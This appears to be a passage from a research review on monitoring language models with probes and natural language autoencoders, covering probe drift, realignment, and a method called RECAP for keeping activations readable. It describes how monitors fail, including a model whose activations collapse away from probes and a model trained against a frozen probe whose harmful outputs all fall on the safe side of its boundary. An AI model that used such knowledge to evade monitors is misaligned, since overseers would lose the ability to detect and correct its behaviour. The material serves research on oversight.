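In ordinary NLA training, the monitored model stays fixed and only the verbalizer and reconstructor learn. Dingeto also trained the monitored model, a small one that had learned from artificial stories, to move its activations towards their reconstructions. Afterwards, even newly fitted probes could no longer recover facts about the stories that probes had been able to read before. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, did not change.

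The cause is that a reconstruction keeps only part of an activation. Let the activation be (a, b), and suppose the reconstruction gets a right but always gives 0 for b, so the squared error is b². If the model is fixed, the error falls only when the tool learns to convey b. If the model can change too, shrinking b also reduces the error. Moving downhill on b² gives

db/dt = −2b, so b(t) = b(0) exp(−2t)

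By time 2, b is below 2 percent of its starting value. The error is then close to zero, but the tool has learned nothing new and whatever b encoded is nearly gone.

Joint-embedding methods collapse in the same way when both embeddings can move towards each other. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear networks, minimising this kind of loss directly always leads to collapse. The stop-gradient prevents this in image models, and freezing the monitored model similarly protects ordinary NLA training. Dingeto's change removed that protection, because the activation, previously a fixed target, could now move towards the prediction.

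The collapse was only partial because the model still had to predict text. The language-modelling loss protects only the directions that matter for prediction. In Dingeto's stories, the place and the object appear before the activation and don't come up again, so the model could lose them without increasing this loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a good predictor's internal state can vary in directions that its output layer ignores. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure what a monitor can still read.

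Dingeto reports collapse at every strength of the pull towards the reconstruction, and gives the range of strengths as 0 to 10. A strength of 0 should mean no pull, so either the range is approximate or the pull isn't the only cause of the collapse.

*Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect as a benefit. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict their own hidden activations as an extra task. The networks became simpler by two measures, and for most of them accuracy on handwritten digits barely changed. Both measures concern the networks' weights, so they don't show whether the activations also lost information that someone might have wanted.

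### Probes that miss what the model still contains

In Dingeto's drift experiments, probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. They were also at chance when Dingeto moved them to a model trained from a different random start. The information was still there, however. Dingeto ran about 7,000 inputs through both models of a pair and fitted an affine map from the new activations to the old ones:

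h_old ≈ A h_new + c

Fitting the map takes no labels, because the old activation is the target. Applying the map before the old probe restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and nearly full recovery required a more general linear change involving 16 to 64 directions. The method requires someone to have kept the old model or a set of its activations.

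Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much milder drift in larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes for four properties and left them unchanged while updating the models through either quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, or LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
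|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases for probes for personal information, compared with 8 percent for probes of whether the model should refuse a request. AUC can also understate the damage. For a probe that detected high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but with the threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate, the share of such situations it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

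New probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so most of the problem was drift. Realignment without labels also repaired all 111 stale probes in a separate set of tests. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC, which is a lenient standard. But the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to their original 0.855.

Some probes perform about as well after the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models trained from the same bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive refusals, changed by only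 −0.011 to +0.027. Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest, so the two sets of results agree where they overlap. Probes for broad properties like harmfulness may last longer than probes for specific facts.

A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable monitor, because AUC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, while a deployed monitor usually has a fixed threshold. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent. A monitor can also start to miss harmful outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that after a model was trained against a frozen probe, all its harmful outputs fell on the safe side of the probe's boundary, although they were still separable from harmless ones.

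How well a probe survives a change in the model also depends on which position in the text it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for who had written a text. Probes that read positions within the text itself transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted to the same version of the model did worse after post-training in four of six model families. Realignment may not fully repair a monitor that reads the last position, because drift isn't the only cause of the failure.

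### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

Training a new NLA takes far more compute than fitting a probe, so it would help if one NLA worked for many versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models. They applied each NLA to 20 fine-tuned copies of its model, each trained to hide a secret word, and measured the change in explained variance. They also measured the activation shift, the squared distance between the copy's and the original's activations for the same input, divided by the variance of the original's activations on neutral prompts.

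| Model | Change in explained variance, neutral prompts | Change, prompts asking for the word | Median activation shift, neutral | Median shift, asking for the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.045 | −0.019 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.048 | −0.045 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.075 | −0.309 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Only the largest model's NLA got noticeably worse. Its explained variance started higher, so even its weakest results were comparable to those of the original Qwen model. Size may not be the reason, since this was also the only Llama model tested. Its activations shifted the most, but its NLA also lost more explained variance for the same amount of shift. Heavier retraining had a much larger effect. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens,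 mostly of code. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the activation shift, which takes little compute, before reusing an NLA.

The improvements in the table are harder to interpret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the spread of the original model's activations to calculate explained variance for every copy. If fine-tuning makes the activations more alike, this measure can improve because there is less variation to reconstruct. For example, an error of 0.15 with a spread of 0.5 gives an explained variance of 0.7. If the spread halves and the error falls to 0.10, the reported value rises to 0.8, but the value calculated from the new spread is 0.6. Reporting the spread for each copy would show whether this happened.

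The NLAs' explanations are better evidence that they can still read these models. When the verbalizer received the difference between a copy's activation and the original's, its explanations contained the secret word for most copies, even when the prompt never mentioned it. A control was necessary because, for Qwen, the word "book" also appeared in 40 percent of explanations for copies with other secret words.

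### Training the model to stay readable

Realignment can't recover information that a model doesn't store. Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), therefore trains the monitored model to keep chosen information readable. It adds linear layers, called heads, that try to predict known facts from an activation, and minimises

language-modelling loss + w × head loss

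In the artificial stories, the heads predicted facts such as the place or the object. These targets come from the data, so the model can't make the task easier by changing them. Yao and colleagues point out that a constant output is the best solution when the labels' representations are learned, but not when the labels are fixed. With two equally common labels, for example, a constant activation can't bring the head loss below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The heads also train alongside the model, so they adapt as its activations change.

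On the stories, new probes could read all the chosen facts, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. NLAs trained on these models almost always stated the chosen facts correctly and developed no private codes.

Dingeto then continued pretraining Pythia-160M with heads that predicted which of a set of common words had appeared in the preceding 64 tokens. The table shows how well new probes, independent of the heads, could detect the words.

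| Words | Weight of head loss | Rare cases weighted more | Added language-modelling loss | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | No | 0.047 nats | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | No | 0.064 nats | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase of 0.010 nats raises perplexity by about 1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this measurement. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15 to 22 percent, which is a large increase for a commercial model.

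RECAP also has a degenerate solution. In the first run with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and a new probe could extract no additional information from the activations. If a word appears in 1 percent of passages, always predicting a 1 percent probability gives a loss of only 0.056 nats. The low loss looked like success, much like the 99 percent accuracy of the monitor that always answers "safe". Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to the cases where a word was present. With a weight of 99 on those cases, the best constant prediction has a loss of 1.37 nats, while perfect predictions still have a loss of zero.

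NLAs trained on Pythia benefited less than the probes. With RECAP, 44 percent of the words in the verbalizer's output were correct, compared with 6 percent without it. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80 percent of the time. Dingeto tried a larger verbalizer and reconstructor and a direct reward for truth, among other changes, but none closed the gap.

Dingeto therefore recommends checking explanations with a probe. In one test, an adversary replaced a correct word in an explanation with a false one, choosing the false word that kept the reconstruction score highest. The score hardly changed, but a probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model. RECAP gave no advantage for words the heads had not covered.

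The benefit also fades quickly when training continues without the heads. The AUC for one group of chosen words fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000, close to the ordinary model's 0.77. Dingeto fitted new probes at each point, so the drop was a loss of readable information rather than drift. Using the heads at every tenth step kept the AUC at about 0.85. To preserve the benefit, a developer would have to keep the heads through all later training.

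Nobody has tested RECAP on a model larger than 160 million parameters, and Dingeto ran most of the experiments with a single random seed. We don't know what downsides RECAP would have in a frontier model, or whether its protection would survive long reinforcement learning. Even in Pythia, changing the activation that held the chosen words barely affected the model's behaviour, so a model could keep information readable for a probe and do its actual computation elsewhere.

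The training targets may be a bigger obstacle than scale. Anyone with the transcript can already see which words appeared in the last 64 tokens. Training a head to predict whether a model intends to deceive would require reliable labels for that intention, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them.
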